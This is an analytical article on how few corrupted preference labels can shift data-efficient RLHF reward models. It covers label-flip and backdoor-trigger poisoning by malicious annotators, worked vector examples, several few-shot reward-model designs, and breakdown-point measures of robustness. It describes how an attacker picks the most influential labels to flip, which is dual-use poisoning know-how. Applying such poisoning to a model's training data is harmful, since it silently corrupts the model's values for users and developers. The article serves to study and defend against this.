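# How few corrupted preference labels it takes to move a data-efficient reward model

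## Preference labels, reward models and two kinds of bad annotator

A reward model is a program that gives numerical scores to an AI system's output. To build one, developers have people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, then fit the model so that its scores agree with those marks as closely as possible. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF, the training method that uses such a model, as three connected processes: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, and training a language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly.

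Many annotators, the people who label the comparisons, are contractors or crowd workers. Some of their labels will be wrong, either because they were tired or because someone paid them to lie. A handful of bad labels makes little difference among several hundred thousand comparisons. But some reward models learn from only tens or hundreds of comparisons, so each label affects them far more.

### From two answers to a score

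A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which one the annotator preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check, since political positions change. The annotator preferred the second answer. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

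A reward model computes its scores from embeddings. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a language model uses to represent a prompt and answer. It is often the network's internal state at the end of the text. An embedding has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model, 4,096 in Mistral 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3.

In this invented example, each embedding has only three numbers. The prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?" Answer A is "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one", with embedding (0.9, 0.2, 0.5). Answer B is a long paragraph on the history of egg cookery, with embedding (0.3, 0.6, 0.4). The annotator prefers A. The pair's difference vector is the preferred answer's embedding minus the rejected answer's, which here is (0.6, −0.4, 0.1).

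The simplest reward model is a single list of weights. To score an answer, it multiplies each number in the embedding by its weight and adds the results. With weights (2, −1, 1), answer A scores 2.1 and answer B scores 0.4, a gap of 1.7. Applying the weights to the difference vector also gives 1.7, so the difference vector is all that such a model can use from the pair.

To get from a gap in scores to a prediction about people, nearly everyone in the field uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

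P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. A gap of zero gives an even chance, a gap of 1.7 gives 85%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the weights that make the labels actually collected as probable as possible, which, as Liu and colleagues note, is ordinary logistic regression on the difference vectors.

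The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. It also allows for some annotators to prefer the lower-scored response. At a gap of 1.7, about 15 annotators in 100 should pick the egg history, even if all of them are careful and honest.

Once the reward model exists, training moves the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution of that trade-off. The new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that the probabilities add to one. If the language model was equally likely to give either egg answer at first, then with τ = 1 the gap of 1.7 makes it 5.5 times as likely to give A as B. With a weaker penalty, τ = 0.5, the ratio is 30 to 1. If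 the gap had the opposite sign, the same odds would favour B, the history of egg cookery. Real training only approximates this solution, but the exponential explains why a modest error in the reward model can change behaviour a lot.

### What a label flip does

A label flip reverses the label on an existing pair and leaves both answers unchanged. In the egg example, B is now labelled the winner, so the subtraction is reversed and the difference vector becomes (−0.6, 0.4, −0.1). Every number changes sign, so the vector keeps its length but points in the opposite direction.

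A flipped label does more damage than a missing one because it moves the sum of difference vectors twice as far. Deleting a pair removes its vector from the sum, while flipping its label removes the vector and then subtracts it again.

Models fitted step by step with logistic regression respond slightly differently. In the example, the model already gives A an 85% chance. Before scaling by the step size, a training step with the honest label therefore moves the weights by 0.15 of the difference vector, while a step with the flipped label moves them by 0.85 of it in the opposite direction. The two steps differ by exactly one difference vector, whatever the current weights are. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved the corresponding result for a simplified form of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on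 preference pairs without a separate reward model, and note that a similar identity holds for linear reward models. An attacker who can see the embeddings can therefore work out before training begins how each flip would change a training step.

A defender can do some of the same calculations. Yang, Xu and Lai's *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) gives each pair an impact score proportional to the length of its difference vector. Flipping a label doesn't change that length, so a defender can use the score to rank pairs by the harm they could do, even if some labels have been flipped, but not to find out which labels are false.

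### Why there is no answer key

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this stage of training, separates rewards that a program can compute, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests, from rewards that a model has to learn from people. It recommends computed rewards wherever the task allows them. Developers fall back on learned reward models for questions such as whether a reply is helpful, where no program can check the annotators' labels.

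The South African example is a bit misleading in this respect, since anyone can look up who the president is. The egg example is more typical. Most people would want the short answer, but a food historian might not, and the historian's label would be neither a mistake nor a lie. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about detail and caution. An answer that one user finds thorough can seem verbose to another, and caution that suits a safety-critical question annoys people in casual conversation.

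Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and doubt that every label reflects a preference. They draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These large shifts occurred without an attacker. They accept that many comparisons involve a clear difference in quality, and that labels on those probably reflect something stable.

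All this makes it easier for a malicious annotator to go unnoticed. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that even screening labels by hand cannot reliably identify the malicious ones, because any of them might reflect an unusual taste. This seems right for a single label, but less obviously so for an annotator who has left a hundred, since labels that look innocent individually can form a suspicious pattern.

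### Careless and malicious annotators

A careless annotator's errors don't depend on how much each label affects the reward model, whereas a malicious annotator reverses the labels that will move it most. This distinction matters more than any other when calculating how few corrupted labels it takes to move the model.

Suppose ten labels affect whether a reward model scores short answers above long ones, and two of them, both favoring short answers, together outweigh the other eight. A careless annotator who gets one label wrong at random will hit one of the eight lesser labels four times out of five, and the model will still score short answers higher. A malicious annotator who flips the two influential labels will make the model score long answers higher, with only one more wrong label than the careless annotator.

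Carelessness is common among annotators. Casper and colleagues list its causes as lack of interest, fading attention, time pressure and pay per example, which rewards cutting corners. In 2023, they were also worried about annotators handing the work to chatbots. Multiple OpenAI contractors have since lost their jobs for doing this, according to Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*.

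Estimates of the share of bad labels are high. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in HH-RLHF, a widely used human-labelled dataset, at 125,334 of 321,600 examples, or 39%. Such a figure is hard to interpret without known correct labels, and it probably includes both mistakes and honest disagreement.

Real careless mistakes also follow more of a pattern than random label flips. The same paper notes that disagreement concentrates on complex or ambiguous prompts, and Casper and colleagues warn that mistakes can be correlated, with many annotators erring in the same direction. Annotators who all use the same chatbot, for example, may well share its mistakes. None of these people is trying to steer the model, but their errors may not cancel out the way independent errors tend to.

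Statisticians often describe an annotator by a number, β, which multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. Someone with a large β nearly always picks the higher-reward answer, someone with β = 0 picks at random, and someone with a negative β reliably picks the worse answer. This models carelessness tolerably well but a clever attacker badly, because the attacker can label 95 pairs honestly, lie on five, and still get a high β. Liu and colleagues raise a milder version of the problem, which is that one person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others, and a single β cannot represent that difference.

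Wu and colleagues suggest that attackers could be people who sign up on crowd-work platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or get hired through an outsourcing firm, people who bribe existing annotators, or people who create fake accounts or take over real ones. Each route takes resources, so they limit the attacker to corrupting a fixed number of labels. They also vary what the attacker knows, because choosing the best labels to flip requires knowledge of the other pairs and of the model, and an ordinary annotator may see little beyond their own queue. In the most extreme of their experiments, corrupting 0.3% of the data was enough for complete success.

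### Flips, added pairs and hidden triggers

Instead of reversing labels, an attacker might add new pairs, writing the prompts and answers as well as the labels. The attacker can then write two answers whose embeddings lie far apart, which produces a long difference vector. But flipping the label on the original egg comparison subtracts its difference vector from the sum twice, while adding a reversed copy subtracts it only once. Yang and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work which found that the number of added pairs an attacker needs grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

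A bad annotator may instead aim to plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines backdoor poisoning as an attack that makes a model err on inputs containing a particular pattern. Casper and colleagues describe a version for preference labels, in which an annotator favours harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears. The model then behaves normally until someone uses the phrase, so ordinary testing is likely to miss the problem. Their example relies on annotators who have open-ended conversations with the model and can introduce the phrase themselves.

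Label flips are the main case here. Annotators usually receive prompts and answers that somebody else has prepared, and their only power is to say which answer is better. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, call this arguably the most realistic scenario for that reason. It is also the one in which malicious and careless annotators do the same thing to the data, so a single calculation can cover both. (NIST uses "label flipping" more loosely, to include new training examples with false labels. Here the term always means reversing a label on a pair that was already there.)

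### How many flips, out of how many labels, to change what?

Kusaka and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues in their paper on attacks, both look for the fewest flips that would bring the trained language model to a behaviour the attacker has chosen in advance. This is a demanding goal, and an attacker who only wants the egg history to outscore the seven-minute answer will usually need fewer flips than one who wants to control the model's behaviour on every prompt. A flip count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the flips are meant to change.

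The share of labels corrupted also depends on the size of the dataset. Six flips are 10% of a set of 60 labels and 0.002% of a set of 300,000. The share is the figure to compare with an annotator's error rate, while the number of flips is closer to a measure of the effort an attacker needs. In a set of 60 labels, one person might easily supply all six.

The flip count is the smallest number of label flips that produces a stated change. There is no answer key showing which labels are true, but computing the flip count doesn't require one, because the count is measured from the existing labels to the nearest set that would give a different result.

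## How data-efficient reward models turn labels into scores

How much one flipped label changes a reward model depends on how the model uses labels to compute its scores. In the simplest design, each label affects the score only through an equally weighted average. Several published designs also use the labels to make choices, such as which parts of a network to read, so a label can affect the score a second way.

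### Averaging the difference vectors

A centroid is an average point. A centroid reward model averages the embeddings of the preferred answers, averages those of the rejected answers, and scores a new answer by how far it lies along the line from the rejected average to the preferred one. Each preferred answer has exactly one rejected partner, so subtracting one average from the other gives the same vector as averaging the difference vectors. With dᵢ for the difference vector of pair i, n for the number of pairs and φ for the embedding of a new answer, the weights and the reward are

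w = (1/n) Σ dᵢ and r = w · φ.

The dot stands for the weighted sum from the egg example. The formula needs no training. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to detect behaviours rather than preferences, and notes that the subtraction cancels whatever the two texts in a pair share. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, averages a network's states over each of two conversations that differ only in the final reply. Because the conversations can differ in length, however, the part they share may not cancel completely.

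The label on pair i decides the sign of dᵢ and nothing else. Its weight is 1/n, so a flip moves w by 2dᵢ/n.

Suppose the model has four pairs. The egg pair has the difference vector (0.6, −0.4, 0.1), and the others have (0.4, 0.2, −0.3), (0.2, −0.6, 0.3) and (−0.2, 0, 0.3). The average is (0.25, −0.2, 0.1). Someone then asks how to defrost a freezer, and the embedding of a short answer minus that of a long one is (0.4, −0.2, 0.2). The dot product of this vector with the average is 0.16, so the short answer scores higher by 0.16. The model's verdict is whichever of the two answers it scores higher, in this case the short one.

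That 0.16 is the sum of the four pairs' contributions, which are 0.085, 0.015, 0.065 and −0.005. All four labels have a weight of one quarter, but the egg pair's contribution is 17 times the size of the last pair's because its difference vector is longer and lies closer to the freezer direction. Flipping the egg label lowers the total by 0.17, just enough to make the long answer win. Flipping the last label would make the short answer win by slightly more.

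Plain averaging often loses little accuracy compared with logistic regression. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found the two about equally accurate on a language model's representations of true and false statements. They also describe averaging doing better when truth and an unrelated feature lie along partly overlapping directions. Logistic regression then tilts its weights to avoid the overlap, while the difference between the averages still points along the truth direction. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports mean scores of 0.724 for averaging and 0.721 for logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

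The two methods can still give different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that logistic regression can find a better direction when the line between the two groups' averages isn't the one that best separates them. None of these comparisons used preference labels, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

### How a trained head turns into a centroid model

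A linear reward head is a single weight vector trained on fixed embeddings to predict preference labels. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation, to stop the head from memorising its training data. With logistic regression and a penalty of strength λ, training minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−w·dᵢ)) + (λ/2)|w|².

At the minimum the slope is zero, and rearranging that condition gives

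w = (1/λn) Σ qᵢdᵢ, where qᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(w·dᵢ)).

qᵢ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the answer the annotator rejected. The trained head is therefore also an average of difference vectors, but weighted by qᵢ. A pair where the model confidently agrees with the label has a qᵢ near zero and contributes little. A pair where the model disagrees with the label, as may well happen when the label is flipped, has a qᵢ above one half.

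A stronger penalty shrinks the weights and so every gap in scores, which moves each qᵢ toward one half. The pairs then count nearly equally, and w points close to the centroid direction. By the formula, w can't be longer than 1/λ if no difference vector is longer than 1. With λ = 10, no gap exceeds 0.1 and every qᵢ lies between 0.475 and 0.525. If the weights start at zero, the first step of training goes in exactly the centroid direction, so stopping very early has a similar effect.

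A stronger result holds for the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest margin between two groups. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) proves that when the two groups are the same size and regularisation passes a certain finite strength, the classifier's direction is exactly the difference between the groups' averages. In preference data the groups are always the same size, because each pair supplies one preferred and one rejected answer.

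Heavy regularisation makes sense when labels are few. Given 100 pairs and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, some set of weights will almost always reproduce every label, including the false ones. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) analyses two bell-shaped clouds of points in many dimensions. It shows that when the scatter is spread fairly evenly across the dimensions, more regularisation always reduces the error, and plain averaging beats both moderate regularisation and a perfect fit to the training data. *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (2020) finds that averaging is the best possible method in a simple case of this kind where the classes are equally common. Real embeddings are messier, so these theorems support averaging only as a sensible default for small datasets.

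In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), regularisation made a large difference on real preference data. The method gives each user a reward direction that combines a shared part with a personal deviation, and it penalises the size of each separately. The paper fits it to 200 users from the Community Alignment dataset, who had a median of 225 pairs each, and compares it with LoRe, an earlier personalisation method. LoRe reproduced 99.5% of its training labels but predicted 61% of held-out ones, while the regularised method reproduced 72.5% and predicted 67%. The ready-made reward model that supplied the embeddings predicted 64% of held-out labels.

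The personal deviations contributed nothing to that gain, since setting them all to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For 60 new users, Eldagla and colleagues kept the shared part fixed and fitted only the deviation, on between 5 and 50 pairs. With five pairs, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the shared direction alone, and with more pairs it was never higher. In a design like this, each label helps fit the shared direction, along with tens of thousands of others, and also helps fit one user's deviation, where it may be one of only five. At least in these data, fitting the deviations gave each label more influence without making the model more accurate.

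### How accurate a probe on frozen embeddings is

A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal states of a frozen language model, whose weights stay fixed. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained linear probes on at most 500 labelled pairs. On a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, the probe picked the preferred answer in 57.7% of pairs from HH-RLHF and in 62.1% and 75.3% of pairs from two other widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. Across models, the HH-RLHF figure ranged from 57% to 62%. Two annotators agree on only about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs, so there may not be much more to learn from these labels.

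More labels don't seem to help much either. Kirin trained a linear probe on 32,000 HH-RLHF pairs, 64 times as many, and it picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time. This probe used a different language model and a penalty so light (λ = 1/32,000) that the result might not resemble a centroid. A small nonlinear network reached 64.9%, and always choosing the longer reply gave 51.8%. An earlier version of the paper reported 84.5% for the linear probe, but Kirin withdrew that figure because the probe had been tested on pairs from its own training data.

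Galatolo and Beloucif also found that the preferred and rejected answers mostly overlap in embedding space, although their centroids are clearly apart. When they shuffled the labels at random, the two centroids coincided. The preference direction is therefore a small, consistent shift within a lot of scatter. Many individual difference vectors will point elsewhere, and some will point against it even if their labels are correct.

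In the full method, the probe labels about 50,000 more pairs, and the language model trains on those. After training with direct preference optimisation on HH-RLHF, models trained on the probe's labels did better in four out of five cases than models trained directly on the 500 original labels. The direct approach needed between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels to catch up. The probe reduces the human labelling needed, but it also means that 500 labels determine about 50,000 others. If a flipped label causes an error in the probe, the probe repeats that error across the larger dataset.

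### Proto-RM: many small averages

*Prototypical Reward Network for Data-Efficient RLHF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Proto-RM, a reward model that has several centroids for preferred answers and several for rejected answers, rather than one of each. The paper calls these centroids prototypes.

Proto-RM first uses the language model GPT-J to turn each prompt and answer into an embedding. It then samples some labelled pairs at random and averages their embeddings into starting prototypes, keeping preferred and rejected answers separate. In the experiments, each starting prototype averaged two examples, so one flipped label among the sampled pairs would make a rejected answer half of a "preferred" prototype and a preferred answer half of a "rejected" one.

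During training, Proto-RM replaces each answer's embedding with a weighted average of the prototypes in that answer's class. Closer prototypes get more weight, in proportion to e^(−D), where D is the prototype's squared distance from the embedding. If a class has two prototypes, at squared distances of 1 and 3, they get 88% and 12% of the weight. The label determines each answer's class, so if it is flipped, Proto-RM averages the wrong class's prototypes for both answers.

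If an answer lies beyond a threshold distance from every prototype in its class, Proto-RM turns it into a new prototype. The threshold depends on the spread of the clusters, which the model learns during training. An unusual answer with a false label could therefore become a prototype on its own, with no other example to dilute it, at least until further training moves it.

Finally, a linear layer turns the rebuilt embedding into a score. Bradley–Terry training adjusts this layer, the prototypes and the network that produces the embeddings, while an extra loss term controls how far apart the prototypes are. The method also drops some near-duplicate prototypes during training, which improved accuracy. Because a label affects training at many points, no single figure like 1/n describes its weight. Its weight depends on whether the labeled pair seeded a prototype, how far the pair's answers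 lie from the others and how much the final training corrects.

Zhang and colleagues compared Proto-RM with an ordinary reward model on 5%, 10% and 20% of three datasets. The table gives accuracy on two of them, WebGPT Comparisons and Summarize from Feedback, along with the ordinary model's accuracy on the full data.

| Dataset | Pairs used | Ordinary reward model | Proto-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 979 | 57.5% | 58.9% |
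| WebGPT | 1,958 | 58.9% | 59.3% |
| WebGPT | 3,916 | 58.4% | 60.6% |
| WebGPT | 19,578 (all) | 60.2% | – |
| Summarize | 9,692 | 65.4% | 67.7% |
| Summarize | 19,384 | 66.5% | 67.8% |
| Summarize | 38,768 | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| Summarize | 193,841 (all) | 68.9% | – |

Proto-RM trained on a fifth of the data roughly matches the ordinary model trained on all of it. Zhang and colleagues fairly present this as evidence of data efficiency. But the ordinary model loses only 1.8 points on WebGPT and 1.4 on Summarize when trained without the same four fifths, so most of those labels added very little in either design.

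On the third, synthetic dataset, both models score about 99% or more even with 5% of the pairs. The rejected answers there are probably easy to spot. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that obviously bad rejected answers may teach a reward model coarse preferences but not subtle ones.

A few-shot reward model is fitted or steered with roughly ten to a few hundred labelled examples. Proto-RM's smallest training set has 979 pairs, which is too many for it to count as few-shot.

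### Activation Reward Models: a dozen labels and a choice of heads

Chai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, used as few as 12 labels. Their method changes some of an existing language model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights.

The signals come from attention heads, small units inside a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The method puts each labelled example into a template with a question about whether a response meets some criterion, or which of two responses meets it better. It then records every attention head's output at the last token and averages each head's outputs over all the examples.

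Most heads have little to do with the criterion, so the method uses REINFORCE, a trial-and-error algorithm, to pick out the useful ones. Each head gets a probability of inclusion. At each step, the algorithm samples a set of heads, tests how well the model judges labelled validation examples with those heads altered, and raises the probabilities of heads that appear in successful sets. The 2025 preprint of the paper used 600 steps. To score a new response, the method overwrites the output of the chosen heads with the stored averages, asks the model whether the response meets the criterion, and takes the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward.

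Each label thus contributes to the average with weight 1/n and also helps determine which heads the method alters. The average is a single mean, whereas a centroid model uses the difference between two means. The formula in the preprint conditions each example's recording on its label, so flipping a label replaces the recording with another one, which is not necessarily the same vector with its sign reversed.

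On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the underlying model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) got 72.0% right when simply asked to judge. With labelled examples it did better:

| Labelled examples | One example's share of the average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.3% | 76.1% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 76.7% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 76.0% |
| 80 | 1.3% | 76.9% |
| 130 | 0.8% | 77.2% |

Going from 12 examples to 130 adds about one point of accuracy and cuts each label's share of the dataset by a factor of about eleven. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have little reason to pay for the other 118 labels. Ordinary fine-tuning on 130 examples reached 73.6%, so the method gets a lot out of a small dataset. The preprint set aside up to 130 examples for each of RewardBench's four categories, or up to 520 across the benchmark.

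It can also change a model's judgments drastically. The preprint includes a benchmark called PreferenceHack, which pairs a correct answer with a wrong one that has some superficially attractive feature. In one part of the benchmark, another language model had lengthened the wrong answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B preferred the correct answer in 1.4% of these pairs without examples, and in 78.4% with 80 honestly labelled examples. A similar number of dishonest labels could plausibly do comparable damage, although Chai and colleagues report that the method is robust to noisy examples.

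### Other ways of choosing

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses labels to choose features. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a language model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, it calculates how often the feature is active on preferred answers minus how often it is active on rejected ones. It keeps the 128 features with the highest differences and the 128 with the lowest, then measures how strongly each answer lines up with the directions of these 256 features. A small reward head is trained to turn these measurements into a score. With only 1,000 labelled examples, SparseRM matched or beat most of the reward models in the paper's comparison.

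With 1,000 pairs, a flip changes a feature's score by 0.002 if the feature is active on only one of the two answers, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. This is too small to displace a feature strongly associated with either preferred or rejected answers, but it could swap the 128th-ranked feature for the 129th. The flipped label then also affects the training of the reward head. SparseRM's training loss ignores any pair whose preferred answer already wins by a set margin, so many uncorrupted labels eventually have no effect on the head. A flipped label usually contradicts what the head has learned, so its pair doesn't reach the margin and continues to influence training.

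*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) presents SARA, a method that rewards simulated robots rather than language models and uses stretches of movement as its examples. SARA splits the labelled pairs into a preferred set and a rejected set, and trains an encoder to give the two sets clearly different representations. It then encodes the whole preferred set as one vector and rewards new behaviour by its similarity to that vector. Each label affects the reward twice, first when the encoder is trained and again when the preferred set is encoded. The encoder can give less weight to examples that don't fit with the rest, which Rajaram and colleagues offer as the reason SARA should tolerate labelling errors. This could help with scattered mistakes, but a group of similar false labels would be harder to discount because they would fit with each other.

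HyRe, the method in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, uses a single network with many reward heads, each of which fits the original training data in a different way. As few as five preference pairs from a new user or task determine how much weight each head gets. Flipping one of five labels changes a fifth of that evidence, but it can only shift weight among the existing heads, so the damage depends on how much those heads disagree.

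## Deciding what counts as moving the model

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad. Its standard test for when bad data have ruined an estimate is the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far. Frank Hampel introduced it in his 1968 doctoral thesis, and in 1983 David Donoho and Peter Huber developed a simpler version for a single dataset of fixed size. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, call it one of the most popular measures of robustness but add that attempts to extend it to new kinds of problem have had mixed success. It is also awkward to apply to reward models.

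### One bad value among five

Suppose five people time how long they boil their eggs and report 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 minutes. The mean and the median are both 7. If the last person types 900 instead of 9, the mean jumps to 185.2 and the median is still 7. That person could push the mean as high as they liked by typing a larger number. If two people do this, the median still lies within the range of the three honest reports. If a third does too, the reports become 5, 6, 900, 900 and 900, and the median is 900.

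This example replaces good data with bad. Under that convention, the breakdown point is the number of replaced values divided by n, the size of the dataset. For the mean it is 1/n, which is 20% here. For the median it is (n+1)/2, rounded down and then divided by n, which is 60% here.

The other convention keeps the original data and adds bad values. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (Lecué and Lerasle, 2017) uses this convention, defining the breakdown point as the bad values' share of the enlarged dataset. One added value can ruin the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/(n+1), or one sixth for five honest reports. The median of those five reports breaks down when five bad ones are added, so its breakdown point is one half.

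Serfling (2009), in *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points*, proves that the two conventions approach the same value as the dataset grows. In small datasets the difference is easy to see. Some statisticians, including Loh (2023) in *Robust statistics*, report the largest share of corrupted data an estimate can tolerate instead of the smallest share that ruins it. The median of five numbers therefore has a breakdown point of 40%, 50% or 60%, depending on the definition.

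### Why label flips never break an average

A label flip is a very restricted kind of replacement. An annotator can only reverse the sign of a difference vector, so they can't introduce an arbitrarily large value.

If no difference vector is longer than 1, their average can't be longer than 1 either, whichever labels the annotator flips. Flipping every label turns the weights w into −w, which has the same length but reverses the model's ranking of every pair of answers. By the textbook definition the model still hasn't broken down, because that would require the weights to grow without bound.

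Infinite weights can't be the test for whether corrupted labels have moved the model. Werner (2021) proves in *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* that a ranking model with a penalty on large weights always has finite weights, however bad the data. All-zero weights give a finite training loss, while the penalty grows without limit as the weights grow, so infinite weights can never be the best fit. The same is true of the linear reward head, whose weight vector has length at most 1/λ if no difference vector is longer than 1.

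This is not good news about robustness. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (He, 2005) shows how to make any estimate formally unbreakable by cutting it off at −n and n. The trick is mathematically legitimate but makes the estimate no more trustworthy. He (2005) recommends following the spirit of the definition rather than the letter, and asking how much bad data would make the result uninformative or unusable.

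The length of a reward model's weight vector is the wrong measure of whether the model has moved, because multiplying every weight by ten leaves every verdict unchanged. *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (2015) makes the same objection about classifiers, where the size of an estimate is a poor guide to how badly it classifies. Tyler (2005), in another *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups"*, gives an example from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most. Tyler constructs an estimate of the data's spread that has a high breakdown point but keeps the ordinary method's directions, so one bad data point can still turn the main direction almost anywhere.

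### How much corruption for how large a change

The breakdown function is the smallest amount of corruption that shifts an estimate by at least a chosen amount. The breakdown point is its value when the chosen amount is infinite. In *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023) apply the function to rankings, which pose the same difficulty as reward models because the distance between two rankings is limited. They argue that no single point is enough for rankings and that one has to look at the whole function. In one of their examples, with four items to rank, corrupting less than 5% of the data could reverse more than half of the item pairs in the consensus ranking.

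The egg timings show why the size of the change matters. Suppose the five people can now report only times between 0 and 10 minutes. The table gives the number of bad reports needed to shift each estimate.

| Shift in the estimate | Bad reports needed, mean | Bad reports needed, median |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 minutes | 1 | 2 |
| At least 3 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| At least 6 minutes | 4 | 3 |

One person who reports 0 instead of 9 lowers the mean by 1.8 minutes and moves the median by at most one minute. But three people who all report 0 lower the median by 7 minutes, to 0, and the mean by only 4.8. When the data are bounded, the median is harder than the mean to move a little but easier to move a lot. The median's reputation for robustness, which is one reason to consider replacing the average in a reward model, comes from a setting where false values can be arbitrarily large.

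### Four changes worth counting

The smallest change is a reversed ranking of two answers. A developer picks two answers to a prompt and asks how many labels would have to be flipped for the model to score the lower one higher. In the four-pair model, flipping the egg label alone reversed the ranking for the freezer question. This test suits a comparison that matters in its own right, such as whether the model scores a refusal above instructions for making a weapon, and it is the easiest of the four to calculate exactly.

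The weakness of this measure is that near-ties are easy to reverse, and reversing them often doesn't matter. Goibert and colleagues found something similar in a case where almost all the rankings took one of two forms, which differed only in the order of two neighbouring items. A small corruption was then enough to change the consensus. They connect this with fake reviews, which can lift a product above its close rivals with little effort. A developer would learn more from the flip counts of many verdicts than from the flip count of one.

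Medical researchers have a similar count for clinical trials, the fragility index, which is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change to alter whether the result is statistically significant. *Fragility measures for typical cases* (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated trial in which 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 controls had a medical event. The difference isn't significant (p = 0.49), but it would be (p = 0.03) if seven of those 15 controls had not had the event.

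All seven must come from the 15 controls who had it, fewer than 2% of the patients. Alexander and colleagues therefore propose a second count, the smallest group size at which more than half of all possible groups contain patients whose changed outcomes would reverse the finding. This count carries over well to labels. The freezer verdict has a flip count of one, but changing the egg label is the only single change that reverses it. A malicious annotator who received pairs at random would need three of the four to have a better than even chance of being able to reverse the verdict.

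One test that doesn't depend on a particular prompt is whether the whole reward direction reverses. Davies and Gather (2006), in *Addendum to the discussion of "Breakdown and groups"*, describe an established definition for directional data, under which an average direction breaks down when it turns through 180°. An attacker who can replace data points with anything needs to replace at most half of them to cause this, and far fewer when the original directions are widely scattered. Difference vectors in real preference data are widely scattered, with only a small consistent shift.

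With label flips, though, an exact 180° turn is nearly useless as a test. A few-shot reward model usually has fewer pairs than its embeddings have dimensions, so its difference vectors are almost always linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others). The average then points exactly backwards only if someone flips every label.

A turn of more than 90° is a better threshold, and Werner describes a breakdown point for classifiers that uses a right angle in this way. The weights have turned that far when the dot product of the old and new weights is negative. If the difference vectors of new pairs are spread evenly over all directions, a model that has turned by more than 90° ranks more than half of those pairs in the opposite order from the old model. In the four-pair model, flipping the egg label turns the weights by 108°, which reverses the ranking of 60% of such pairs.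 Flipping the third label as well increases the turn to 156°.

The angle between two weight vectors can mislead because real embeddings don't point evenly in all directions. Werner gives the example of the weights (0.1, 2) and (0.2, −1), which are 166° apart but put the points (5, 0.2), (6, 0.3) and (1, 0.1) in the same order, because the first number varies much more than the second. The direction test is a convenient summary of general damage because it needs no test prompts, but it's worth checking against some actual verdicts.

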